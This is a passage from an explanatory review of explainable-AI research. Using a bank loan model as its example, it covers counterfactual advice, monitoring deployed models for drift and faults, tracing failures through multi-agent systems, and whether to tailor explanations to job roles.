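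Finally, advice can go out of date. Suppose the applicant spends a year reducing the debt ratio to 26%, for a score of 49. Meanwhile the bank retrains the model on newer loans, and each extra dependent now adds 5 points instead of 4. The new score is 51, so the bank refuses the loan again. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) examines another possibility, that the applicant makes only part of the change. With a debt ratio of 32%, the score would be 55 under the old model, and the applicant would need new advice.

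The cutoff for approval can change even when the model stays the same. Suppose the bank has money for 700 loans and 700 applicants qualify. If another 100 who were refused follow its advice, 800 people qualify and the bank has to raise the cutoff. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes accounting for this when choosing who receives advice and what score they should aim for. Setting a separate target for each person made the advice more reliable, but people had to do more to follow it. A common target was generally the better compromise unless the advice had to be very reliable.

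A simpler solution for a bank with enough money to lend would be to honour its advice for a fixed period, for example by judging the applicant under the old model for a year. The head of lending can make that promise, but a data scientist can't, because the bank might lose money on it.

### Whether people can use the advice

Researchers have only recently begun to test counterfactual advice on people, and the results depend a good deal on how the advice is presented. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people without special training to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan. Some saw a single target value for each input, while others saw a range of values that would lead to approval. Both groups then answered 12 questions, such as which change would get the loan approved and whether a new application would succeed.

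People who saw ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. Many in the second group assumed that an application close to the target would probably succeed, which is often false for a complicated model. The comparison was somewhat uneven because a range contains more information than a single value, but a bank can choose to provide that information. An applicant told to get below 27% knows that 26.5% is enough, which they couldn't know if they were told only to reach 26%.

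The researchers also compared tables, text and simple charts, and found no detectable difference in understanding, although people took about eight minutes to answer with text and six with charts. The business users who asked for a text summary might therefore have liked it better without understanding more. But those users were looking at LIME weights rather than target values, so the result may not apply to them.

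*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence for ranges. In this experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI model. Those who saw ranges made better estimates than those who saw no explanation, and later chose to rely on the AI more often. Single values produced no significant improvement. The researchers conclude that ranges are superior, but the differences between the types of explanation weren't statistically significant. No type helped people predict what the AI would estimate for a new house, so the participants may have learned to use the explanations without learning how the model worked.

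Unlike those two experiments, the one in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) required participants to plan around circumstances that the software didn't know about. Participants played career counsellors to students whom an employer had rejected for an internship, and chose courses for them to take before reapplying. The students were short of money, so they needed to succeed as soon as possible.

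Participants saw either a counterfactual, which listed one set of improvements that would be enough, or reason codes, which ranked the three most important skills. Lenders already use reason codes to explain refusals. The software that produced the explanations didn't know when the college offered each course. These are the results for the 100 people in the main experiment:

| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
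|---|---|---|
| Successful applications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters needed when the timetable suited the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters needed when it didn't | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this explanation | 74% | 26% |

Counterfactuals didn't lead to significantly more successful applications. When the timetable was awkward, most people followed the counterfactual anyway and missed a quicker plan. People with reason codes thought more about time. In a later experiment, showing two counterfactuals led to more successful applications than reason codes did, but the plans were still slower when the timetable was awkward. Adding the size of each skill's influence to the reason codes didn't significantly improve the results.

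The researchers designed the awkward timetables to allow a quicker plan, so the experiment shows that counterfactuals can mislead people but not how often they do. Still, a bank representative may be in much the same position as the counsellors, knowing something that isn't in the model's data, such as that a customer's car loan ends in March. A list of reasons and a couple of possible changes would probably help that representative more than a single instruction.

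People's preferences are a poor guide here, since three-quarters of the participants preferred the explanation that did no better overall. That is also a reason to be cautious about *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), in which people rated explanations about credit scores and staff turnover. They found explanations that told them what to do more actionable than counterfactuals. "Pay off the car loan" is clearer than "your debt ratio would have to be below 27%", but a rating doesn't show that anyone could follow the advice or that it would work.

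All four studies used invented situations, and none tested business owners. To find out whether advice helps a bank, researchers would have to follow customers who were refused loans and see whether they later reapplied and repaid their loans.

### The owner's question and the customer's

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) separates two questions a refused borrower might ask: what led to the refusal, and how to improve their chances next time. The answers can differ, as they do for the applicant with three dependents. The head of lending asks instead whether the bank should rely on this model at all.

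To judge a loan model, a bank's head of lending needs to know the profit at different cut-offs and whether the bank's credit analysts would make better decisions without the model. Counterfactual explanations can advise customers on what to change, but they don't show the bank what it should change itself. The bank controls the size of its loans, how long people have to repay them and which applications a credit analyst reviews. None of these is an input to the model, so no counterfactual will include a change to them.

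Counterfactuals can still help if the bank uses them on many applications at once. Budde and colleagues note that without causal knowledge, counterfactuals are mainly useful for auditing a model, for example to uncover hidden bias. In an audit, the data scientist should let the number of dependents vary after all. If a large share of refused parents would have been approved without children, the head of lending may decide not to use this input, or this model. The clients in Dhanorkar's study asked how it helped to know about a factor they couldn't change, but knowing about it can help a great deal in deciding whether to use the model.

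Some businesses build models mainly to learn what they could do differently. One of Hong's interviewees used a model to study which features of a social media service were associated with users returning, and cared more about identifying those features than about the model's accuracy. Another worked on a model that detected faults in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money, so a manager will ask for the reason. Knowing which factor caused a failure could also help prevent the next one.

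These uses depend on cause and effect, which most models don't establish. People who use more features of a social media service may come back more often because they already like it, in which case pushing a feature on everyone else would achieve little. A chief scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that finding causal factors was "the holy grail of explainability". But a business owner, unlike a customer, can look for them by running an experiment. The bank could refinance the debts of a random half of its borderline borrowers and compare how many in each half default. If the numbers were the same, lower repayments would have improved the borrowers' scores without making them safer to lend to.

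## Explanations for the people who monitor and maintain a deployed model

The people who look after a deployed model are often not the people who built it. A product manager told Dhanorkar and colleagues about a finance client whose data science team at first included someone who knew about the "caring and feeding" of an AI model. In later projects with the same client, nobody had that job, and responsibility for the model fell to IT operations staff with limited experience of AI. Such staff know how to keep software running, but a model's output can get steadily worse even when the software is running normally.

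At the bank, an operations engineer who sees the average risk score rising might not know whether to restart a server, call the data scientist or do nothing. The attributions of +5, +8 and +8 wouldn't help, because they describe one applicant and the engineer has to explain a change across thousands.

### Who can do the job

The people Decker and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who monitors AI systems in industry, or will do so. Some named automation engineers, service technicians or machine operators, who would need training and well-designed dashboards. Others thought only data scientists and AI engineers could do the work, because so much of it depends on their knowledge. Some expected whole teams to share it, though there aren't enough skilled people to staff such teams.

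These answers may conflict less than they seem. An operations engineer can notice that a column of data has gone blank and restore it, but deciding whether to retrain the model requires a data scientist. Only two of the 36 interviewees were service technicians, so most of the opinions about what non-experts can manage came from people in other roles.

The interviewees also disagreed about whether to monitor the model's behavior or the data it receives. For some uses, the advice was to watch only a business figure, such as a factory's output, and look into the AI when that figure falls. At the bank, this could be the number of loans approved or the share of borrowers who default. A fall in approvals shows up the same day, but defaults can take a year or more, so a model that approves the wrong people could go unnoticed for that long.

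### What a useful alert contains

Decker and colleagues drew up a list of 14 things that explanations should provide for monitoring and maintenance. Suppose an update to the bank's mobile app makes it send applicants' monthly income to the loan model instead of their yearly income. An alert that met six of the requirements might look like this:

| Requirement | Possible alert at the bank |
|---|---|
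| Type of error | Wrong data from the mobile app |
| Urgency | High, because the bank is refusing people who qualify |
| Cause | Since Tuesday's update, the app has sent monthly income |
| Recommended action | Stop automatic refusals and restore the previous version of the app |
| What happens if nobody acts | The bank will refuse almost everyone who applies through the app |
| Certainty | High: the income was wrong in all 20 applications checked |

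Most of the other requirements concern the model itself. The people monitoring it want to understand how it works, why it made a particular decision, which inputs matter and whether the data have shifted. They also want to look at details when necessary, talk to domain experts and get suggestions for adjusting the model.

Feature attribution could supply only a small part of this alert. It would show income adding about 23 points to the score of an applicant with an average income, who should get no points for it, but it wouldn't show that the app was responsible. The monitoring software needs a record of recent updates to trace the problem to the app, and the number of applications to estimate the consequences. A good alert therefore depends at least as much on connecting the bank's records as on a better explanation method.

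Interviewees wanted the items on this list, but the study didn't test whether such alerts help anyone fix problems faster. The recommended action is probably the riskiest item, because an engineer who knows little about AI can't easily tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

### Weighting drift by importance

Monitoring software often checks each input for drift. In a model with 60 inputs, a few will usually be drifting, and most of those changes may not matter. One organisation told Bhatt and colleagues that it could calculate how far each input had drifted, but wanted to cross-reference this with how strongly each input affected the model.

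The loan model shows why. Suppose the average debt ratio among applicants rises from 30% to 36%, and their average income from $50,000 to $56,000. If the typical spread is 12 percentage points for debt ratios and $12,000 for incomes, each average has moved by half the typical spread, and a drift detector could rate the two changes as equal. Their effects on the average score are different:

Effect on average score = weight of the input × change in its average

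- Debt ratio: 1 × 6 = +6
- Income: −0.5 × 6 = −3

The average score rises from 40 to 43, and an engineer with time to investigate only one input should start with debt. The engineer should also look at the two effects separately, because they can cancel out. If the debt ratio had risen by 3 points instead of 6, the average score would have stayed at 40.

This multiplication is exact only because the loan model is linear. For an opaque model, monitoring software can compute feature attributions for recent cases and compare them with those for the training data. *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, the documentation for an AWS monitoring service, illustrates this with an imaginary college admissions model. In the training data, the average attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, the order is reversed.

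The software goes through the inputs in their live order and divides each one's training attribution by log₂(position + 1), so that an important input counts for less if it has dropped down the list:

0.05 ÷ 1 + 0.50 ÷ 1.58 + 0.70 ÷ 2 = 0.72

The original order would give 1.04. Dividing 0.72 by 1.04 gives 0.69, and the software raises an alert for anything below 0.90.

The formula uses only the order of importance of the inputs in the live data, not the size of their attributions. If debt were still the loan model's most important input, followed by income and dependents, the result would be exactly 1 and there would be no alert, even though the average score had risen by 3 points. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead compares the whole distribution of attributions, which could reveal a change like this. Amazon closed its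 service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

### What a drift alarm can't show

None of these calculations can show whether the model has become wrong. The rise from 40 to 43 might be correct, because people who spend more of their income on debt may be more likely to default. But an applicant with the old average income and debt ratio had $35,000 a year left after repayments, and one with the new averages has about $35,800. If prices haven't risen, the new applicants may be no riskier than the old ones, and the bank could be refusing some of them for no good reason. The bank has to wait to see who repays, and it will never know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

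A model can also become inaccurate without any drift in its inputs. If employers start laying people off, applicants with the same incomes and debts as before are more likely to default, but the alarm won't go off because the inputs haven't changed. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) tests for a change in the model's error and traces it to particular inputs. That comes closer to what the bank needs to know, but the bank would still have to wait to see which borrowers default before it could measure the error.

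Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to existing datasets and produced examples of both a harmless alarm and a hidden problem. In data on US consumer spending, a drift detector raised an alarm for every batch, although the models performed as well as before. In data on criminal defendants, they altered age and race. The share of people wrongly classed as high-risk rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group, and age was not among the five features SHAP ranked highest, either before or after the change.

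SHAP was working correctly, since it describes the model and the model hadn't changed. Zafar and colleagues conclude that stable explanations are not evidence of fairness, and that a team also has to compare error rates between groups. In live use, the team can't calculate those rates until it knows the outcomes.

In the meantime, they recommend an audit if any of several signals changes, such as the ranking of inputs or the model's estimated performance. This rule would have triggered an audit in all 22 main tests. But the data had drifted in every test, so the result doesn't show how often the rule would raise false alarms when data hasn't drifted. The researchers acknowledge the risk of alert fatigue, which is serious for an operations team that can't judge which alerts to ignore.

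Even an important input can drift without doing harm. If debt has risen only among applicants with scores below 30, they will all still get their loans. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) therefore try to estimate which changes hurt a model's performance. Their software matches each recent case with its likeliest earlier counterpart, switches the inputs between old and new values, and uses Shapley values to divide the estimated change in performance among the inputs. They note that estimating performance without outcomes requires assumptions about how the data has changed, for example that the inputs have changed but their relationship to the outcome hasn't.

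The right repair depends on the cause. A bank may have to retrain its model if debt now predicts default differently. If the cause is the faulty mobile app, retraining would only fit the model to wrong incomes. Decker, Thon and colleagues similarly point out that retraining won't solve the problem of a broken sensor.

### When an output surprises someone

People often ask for an explanation because they expected a different output. One researcher in Dhanorkar's study called this "expectation mismatch" and said it was common. It may well be the main reason for requests after launch, but the study didn't count them. Clients of the service that listed medical specialists expected its list to be at least as good as the one people used to compile by hand. When they noticed that a name was missing, the cause was sometimes a fault in the step that merged records of the same person.

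A technical strategist in the same study said explanations help to separate "model mistakes versus decision disagreements". The data and the surrounding software can also be at fault. Suppose a loan officer is surprised that the bank has refused a long-standing customer:

| Possible cause | How to check | Who can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's record is wrong | Compare it with the customer's documents | Loan officer |
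| The software sends the model the wrong data | Calculate the score by hand from the record and compare it with the live score | Operations engineer |
| The model misjudges this kind of customer | Find out how many similar borrowers repaid | Data scientist |
| The officer disagrees with the decision | Ask whether the officer accepts the estimate of the risk but would lend anyway | Head of lending |

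The refused applicant's record might still include a car loan that they have paid off. If the true debt ratio is 26%, the score should be 49 and the bank should approve the loan. If the record is right but the live score is 79 instead of 61, the app has probably sent a monthly income of $3,333. The attributions would then show 23 points for income, which accurately describes what the model did with the wrong number. Correcting the income would bring the score back to 61, so the bank would still refuse the loan and the officer might still want a reason.

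A model error is harder to prove, because one refused customer who would have repaid doesn't show that the model is wrong. In the bank's test, 84% of borrowers with scores between 45 and 50 repaid their loans, and lending to them still lost money. To check for an error, the data scientist has to look at a group of similar customers. If the officer's only objection is that the bank should make exceptions for loyal customers, explaining the score won't resolve it.

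Much of the trouble after release that Hong and colleagues heard about came from the surrounding software, so that software is worth checking early. In one case, a lead data scientist asked a colleague to check a model's settings before the team connected it to the company's software, and the colleague said to reuse the old ones. Other investigations were slow because they required rerunning large amounts of past data, and a data engineer at a bank said results could take several days. Comparing one record with a customer's documents takes minutes, so it makes sense to do that first.

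Monitoring is still necessary, however, because not every wrong decision surprises people. A loan officer will question the refusal of a good customer, but probably nobody will question the approval of a bad one until that customer stops paying.

### Faults in rented language models

A company that builds a product on another company's language model may see only the inputs, the outputs and its own logs. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained that its answers were getting worse. At first this looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) traced part of the problem to a bug that affected a small share of requests to one model from 5 August and became more harmful from 29 August. Another bug affected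 two models from 26 August.

Anthropic later identified three bugs and attributed the reported problems to "infrastructure bugs alone" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. The symptoms differed between platforms and models, which made the causes hard to find, and Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice.

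So even the company that built the model had trouble telling a software fault from ordinary variation. A bank using Claude to draft letters couldn't have found these bugs by studying its own prompts or an explanation of one bad letter. But it could have noticed the decline by sending the same test requests every day and grading the answers. If the grades fell when the bank had changed nothing, its operations staff would have had good reason to contact the supplier or switch to another model.

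### Tracing a failure through several agents

Finding the cause of a failure takes longer when a product uses agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Researchers call the search for the responsible step "failure attribution". *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the point where a failure becomes visible from the earlier, decisive step that led to it. A step is decisive if the agents succeed when it is corrected and they continue from there, so a failure may have more than one decisive step.

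One agent at the bank might misread a monthly salary as a yearly one. A second then calculates the risk score, a third checks the figures against the documents but misses the mistake, and a fourth writes the refusal letter. The customer complains about the letter, though the agent that wrote it did nothing wrong. *CoLFA* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive error, so it would hold the first agent responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would choose the third, because its job was to catch such mistakes and the refusal was avoidable until it missed this one. The bank should probably fix both agents, but researchers who score answers as right or wrong have to pick one agent as the correct answer.

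Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, had experts label the responsible agent and step, and tested how well language models could find them. These are the results for a method in which a language model searches the records:

| Information available | Found the right agent | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, inputs and a description of the system | 66% | 30% |
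| The same, plus the ability to rerun parts of the task | 67% | 33% |

The step is harder to find than the agent, partly because one agent may act many times, so a guess can name the right agent but the wrong step, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. Early mistakes were particularly hard to locate in one of Chen's systems, where accuracy was 8% for failures in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third.

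The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But even a much better model can't read an input that nobody recorded. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a run in which a coordinating agent marked constraints at step 14 and a web-browsing agent overlooked them at step 16. Without the browsing agent's input, an engineer couldn't tell whether it had ignored the constraints or never received them, which are faults that need different fixes. Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures in an earlier collection of 184 that contained only outputs.

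The test conditions were also generous, since the models had the correct answer to the failed task, while operations staff often have only a complaint. Without that answer, accuracy for the step fell from 30% to 26% when full records were available.

Complete records can be long and repetitive, which makes searching them with a language model slow and expensive. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses a language model only to turn the records into a form that a much lighter program can search. The method took 79% less time than the fastest method that relied on a language model throughout, and it found the right step more often.

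The bank has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong. For each step, it would need the exact prompt, the documents and earlier messages the agent received, the results from its tools, and the model's version and settings. The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, although it may not reflect how the model reached its output. Hardly anyone in Balayn's interviews asked for a log of inputs and outputs, perhaps because few of them had needed to trace a failure. Such a log would contain customers' salaries and debts, so a reviewer should help decide who can read it and how long the bank keeps it.

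## Whether job role is the right thing to tailor explanations to

A bank could tailor its explanations by job title, with different ones for product managers, loan officers and validators. This is easy to organise because the bank already knows everyone's title. But it only makes sense if people who share a title need similar explanations and those needs differ between titles. Several researchers doubt this, and most of the experiments that might settle the question have tested something else.

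### What job titles hide

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, find that earlier researchers sorted people either by role, as Tomsett's and Hong's teams did, or by expertise, usually on a scale from novice to expert.

Their main objection to roles is that a single label stands for both what people know and what they want. An auditor may want the same debugging details as a model's builders without knowing as much about machine learning. Researchers tend to assume that only builders need those details, because builders know the most about machine learning. Hong's "consumers" could be doctors or patients, who know very different amounts about medicine. Needs also change while the job title stays the same. A loan officer who has used the loan model for a year will probably ask different questions than on the first day.

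Expertise scales have a different weakness in that they overlook what people have learned from experience. Suresh and colleagues mention a study of medical practitioners who wanted a basic introduction to AI. A scale of machine-learning expertise would have classed them as novices, but they already knew from other clinical technology that a model's output wouldn't be perfect, and they could suggest cases to test it on.

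### Describing people by knowledge and purpose

Suresh and colleagues propose describing what people know separately from what they need. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge: formal, which comes from long education; instrumental, which is skill in applying theory and using tools; and personal, which comes from a person's own life and values. Each kind can be about machine learning, about the field the data come from, or about the "milieu", the wider surroundings and society in which people encounter the system.

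The researchers tested these categories on 58 papers about explanation. The table gives an example of each kind of knowledge for the loan model and the number of papers that mention people with that kind of knowledge.

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training a model (15) | Using software such as SHAP (23) | Private tricks for choosing a model's settings (2) |
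| Lending | The theory of credit risk (19) | Assessing an application (17) | Memories of borrowers who defaulted (12) |
| Milieu | Research on discrimination in lending (4) | Familiarity with other automated systems (10) | Having been refused a loan (13) |

Needs have three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which are too broad to design for directly. Below them are seven objectives:

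| Objective | Example at the bank | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Debug or improve the model | Find out why so many applicants have three dependents | 21 |
| Comply with rules | Check that the model doesn't discriminate unlawfully | 17 |
| Decide how to act on an output | Choose whether to refer a borderline application | 13 |
| Justify an action | Tell an applicant why the bank refused the loan | 21 |
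| Understand how one's data is used | Learn whether an old loan helped to train the model | 6 |
| Learn about the field | Discover which debts tend to precede a default | 10 |
| Contest a decision | Show that the debt ratio on file is wrong | 7 |

The lowest level consists of five tasks: judging whether a prediction is reliable, detecting mistakes or discrimination, finding out what information the model uses, seeing how each factor influences the output, and learning the model's strengths and limitations. One task can serve several objectives. Detecting discrimination, for instance, helps the bank comply with the law and an applicant contest a refusal. Counterfactuals and other methods are ways to carry out a task, so a team would choose the method last.

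One product manager at the bank used to be a credit analyst, and another trained models at a software company and has never assessed a loan. Both have to justify the refused applicant's score to the head of lending, so both need to know how each factor influenced it. The former analyst knows how a debt ratio of 38% affects a household, but may misread the +8 as relative to the cut-off. The former model builder reads the +8 correctly but doesn't know whether 38% is unusual. An explanation should give them the same facts, but explain the +8 to the former analyst and typical debt ratios to the former model builder.

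A month later, the product manager who used to be an analyst has to check whether the model complies with the rules on discrimination. She or he now needs much the same information as the validator, and has less in common with the other product manager. In this example, the person's objective determines what the explanation should contain, and their knowledge determines how much of it needs introducing.

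Suresh and colleagues found each of their categories in more than one paper. A few papers also mentioned persuading the user, which didn't fit the categories. The researchers left it out because it is the company's aim, not the user's. These findings show that their vocabulary covers the research, but not that teams who use it produce better explanations. The researchers coded the papers themselves and selected only those that discussed users in some detail.

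Few papers covered people's need to contest a decision or understand how their data is used, and most of those that did made legal arguments for these needs without offering a way to meet them.

Nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 combinations, even before counting people who have several kinds of knowledge at once. A bank could not design an explanation for each combination, but it could use the categories as a checklist when asking people what they need.

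The framework is less specific about when needs arise. Suresh and colleagues place the objectives in four broad phases, from development to the model's later effects, and expect projects to return to earlier phases. They kept this timeline loose on purpose. People associate each phase with certain jobs, so tying each objective to one phase might have brought back the old roles.

### People who hold several roles

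For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals, for an average of 23 minutes each, about AI and autonomous systems they had developed or used. Many of the systems were military, such as command-and-control software, though one interviewee supported lawyers and another advised organisations on resolving conflicts.

The researchers found that people in different roles needed different explanations only to a limited extent, although they had expected such differences and the consent form mentioned tailoring explanations to a person's role. All but two of the interviewees had experience of more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same things explained in the same way. Lawyers and contracting staff had similar needs, for example, and both end users and policy analysts wanted to know about unusual cases in which a system might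 fail.

Despite this, the researchers present their results as a "playbook" arranged by role. Its lists overlap too. Four of the nine include the system's assumptions and the limits within which it works, and six include access to its developers.

By the researchers' count, only about half of the interviewees always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. This figure is rather uncertain because the researchers identify three people who explicitly wanted to know how the AI worked and four who said they didn't care or didn't need to know, and the rest of the count depends on how they interpreted less direct answers. It is still a good reason not to assume that everyone in a given job wants an explanation. One interviewee had never fully understood a system but had worked with it long enough to trust it.

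Thirteen of the 18 participants talked about what other people needed to understand, while fewer talked about their own need for explanations. Some had to explain a system themselves. One, who sometimes had to give a system's answer to a commander, said, "I don't like using something that I can't explain."

An explanation may have a second audience, which complicates tailoring. A loan officer might understand the attributions of +5, +8 and +8 but be unable to explain them to the applicant. If so, the bank needs to consider what the applicant knows as well as what the officer knows.

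Hoffman and colleagues still consider roles relevant, but they think researchers should look at the role a person has at the time instead of treating people as members of fixed groups. At the bank, this would mean asking whether a product manager is currently buying a model, training staff or dealing with complaints.

The interviewees were all mid-career or later and had postgraduate degrees, so they had had time to take on several roles. A junior loan officer may have only one. The study is therefore good evidence that job titles describe senior people poorly, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

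### Sorting people by purpose

A simpler scheme comes from Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*. They warn that professional titles can separate people who want the same thing. Data scientists and theorists, for example, may both simply want to understand a model better. They propose four groups based mainly on purpose:

| Group | Purpose | Knowledge of the field | Technical knowledge |
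|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Analyse, debug and improve the model | Low | High |
| Operators | Use its outputs to support decisions | High | Low |
| Validators | Assess fairness, robustness and compliance | Medium | Medium |
| Subjects | Understand, contest or come to trust decisions about them | Low | Low |

A person can move between groups. A developer who helps audit a model becomes a validator during the audit and should get explanations suited to it. Dhar and colleagues also recommend feature attribution for developers and validators, and counterfactuals for everyone except developers.

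Four groups are much easier to work with than 63 combinations, but the scheme loses some of what made Suresh's useful. It gives each purpose a fixed level of knowledge, even though the refused applicant could be an accountant who understands debt ratios better than the developer does. It also has no obvious place for the head of lending, who needs to know whether the bank should use the model at all. Operators are the closest group, but Dhar and colleagues describe them as people, such as doctors and bankers, who use the model's outputs to make decisions, and the head of lending rarely decides individual applications.

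The researchers demonstrate their scheme on an imagined case, so nobody yet knows whether sorting people by purpose leads to better explanations than sorting them by job title.

### People with and without an AI background

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's background changes how they see explanations. It compared 96 students taking an AI course at a US university with 83 online workers who knew nothing about programming or AI. A knowledge test confirmed the difference. The groups were similar in age and education.

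All participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their commentary. One explained each move in ordinary language, and another only announced it. The third displayed unlabelled numbers, the program's estimates of the future reward from each possible move. Participants saw each robot succeed and fail, then ranked all three on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired and whether they deserved a second chance.

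The robot that gave reasons ranked first overall, but the groups differed on the robots below it. People without an AI background had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, and the reverse was true for the numerical robot.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. Students rated the robot that gave numbers as less understandable but more intelligent than the one that made announcements. Many thought the numbers came from an algorithm they could debug, though only a few worked out what the numbers meant. Some people without an AI background reasoned that anything so hard to understand must be clever. They also liked the announcements, which assured them that the robot was doing what it said, a use the researchers hadn't planned.

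At the bank, a column of attributions could therefore impress both a data scientist and a loan officer even if neither learned much from it. In Kaur's experiments, machine-learning practitioners similarly trusted charts they had misread. A technical background may help people use numbers, but it doesn't seem to make them less easily impressed by numbers.

The experiment measured participants' impressions but didn't test their understanding by having them predict the robots' next moves or find a fault. It also compared students with online workers, who may differ in more than their knowledge of AI, and neither group was doing its own job. The results show that background can affect how people see an explanation, but not what a data scientist or a loan officer needs at work.

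### Age, personality and experience

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked whether adapting explanations to people's personal characteristics is worthwhile. They recruited 149 people online, aged 18 to 67, to check comments that an AI system had classed as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced the system. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many of the 100 comments as they could, and they could correct the system's verdict and the weight it gave to a word.

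The researchers recorded participants' age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. They compared these with how much participants used the explanations, how much they trusted the system, how well they thought they understood it and how well they actually did. They measured actual understanding with 12 questions worth 15 points in total.

Only age and openness to new ideas predicted actual understanding, and neither had a large effect. Scores were about half a point lower on average for every ten years of age, and for every point on the seven-point openness scale. Age and the five personality traits together explained about 11% of the differences in scores. The researchers suspect that the result for openness is a measurement error, because their short personality test is known to measure that trait less reliably.

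People's sense of how well they understood the system was also almost unrelated to how well they did on the questions. The correlation was 0.014, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

This is a good reason not to make loan officers take a personality test before they see an explanation. The study doesn't show that expertise is unimportant, because hardly any participants had much of it. They rated their experience with AI between 1 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone also received the same kind of explanation, so the study couldn't test whether older people, for example, would have done better with another kind. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that researchers look instead at larger groups with more marked differences, such as data scientists, domain experts and auditors.

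### Whether the format matters

An experiment by Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) casts doubt on the idea that job role matters mainly because people like their information in different forms, such as text for a bank's head of lending and charts for its data scientist. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, they asked 213 people to adjust the settings of a simulated egg-cooking machine to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. The settings included the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude, and participants had five attempts at each egg.

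An AI system recommended a starting point that was slightly wrong. Participants first cooked three eggs with only this recommendation, then three more with an explanation of which settings to adjust. A third of the participants saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as text.

Participants cooked 185 of 639 eggs perfectly without an explanation (29%) and 344 of 639 with one (54%). They also said they understood the system better and trusted it more with an explanation. The three formats did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

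Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because the eggs without an explanation always came first. Practice can't explain why the three formats had similar results, because the researchers assigned the formats at random. But with 71 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference between them.

The explanations were also more like advice than most of those in the loan example. The rules and the text gave a narrow range for each setting that needed changing, so people could use them without knowing how the system worked. An applicant would probably find "Try a debt ratio between 24% and 26%" equally useful whether it was written as a sentence or shown in a chart, but neither form would be much help to a data scientist looking for a fault.

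The result agrees with VanNostrand's experiment on loan refusals, in which tables, text and charts led to similar understanding. Experts may be an exception. In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024), participants with more expertise understood text better than graphs, while the format made no difference to non-experts. For a general audience, a team should probably focus on the explanation's content rather than its format.

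### The missing experiment

To find out whether job role matters, researchers would need to give several types of explanation to people with different jobs on the same kind of project and measure how well each person did. No such experiment seems to have been published. No published experiment seems to combine job role with the stages of the AI lifecycle either, so the idea that a product manager needs one explanation before release and another afterwards rests on interviews.

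The closest evidence concerns levels of experience within one profession, cybersecurity. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) found that novice analysts trusted plain-language reasons too much, while professionals preferred structured or editable explanations. It recommends that trainees see plain language first and then a counterfactual, that senior analysts start with the model's confidence and a counterfactual, and that executives start with a summary. But trainees and senior analysts differ in experience as well as rank, so the finding supports tailoring to knowledge at least as much as to job.

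Other studies vary expertise directly. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has ten novices and ten experts interpret three types of explanation, two global and one local. With so few people, the study could detect only a very large difference between the groups. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) compares a classifier of familiar handwritten digits with one of digits in Kannada, an Indian script that many people can't read. It also cites an experiment by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations increased domain experts' trust in a system but not non-experts' trust.

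What people are experts in affects which explanations they need. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes between knowledge of the field, of data analysis and of AI. It reports that domain experts rely less on local explanations, because they can often decide from the raw data, and care more about how a model works overall. An experienced credit analyst at the bank may hardly need the three attributions for one applicant but want to know how the model treats debt in general. A new loan officer with the same access to the model might need the attributions and have little use for the general account.

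### Why the interviews and experiments seem to disagree

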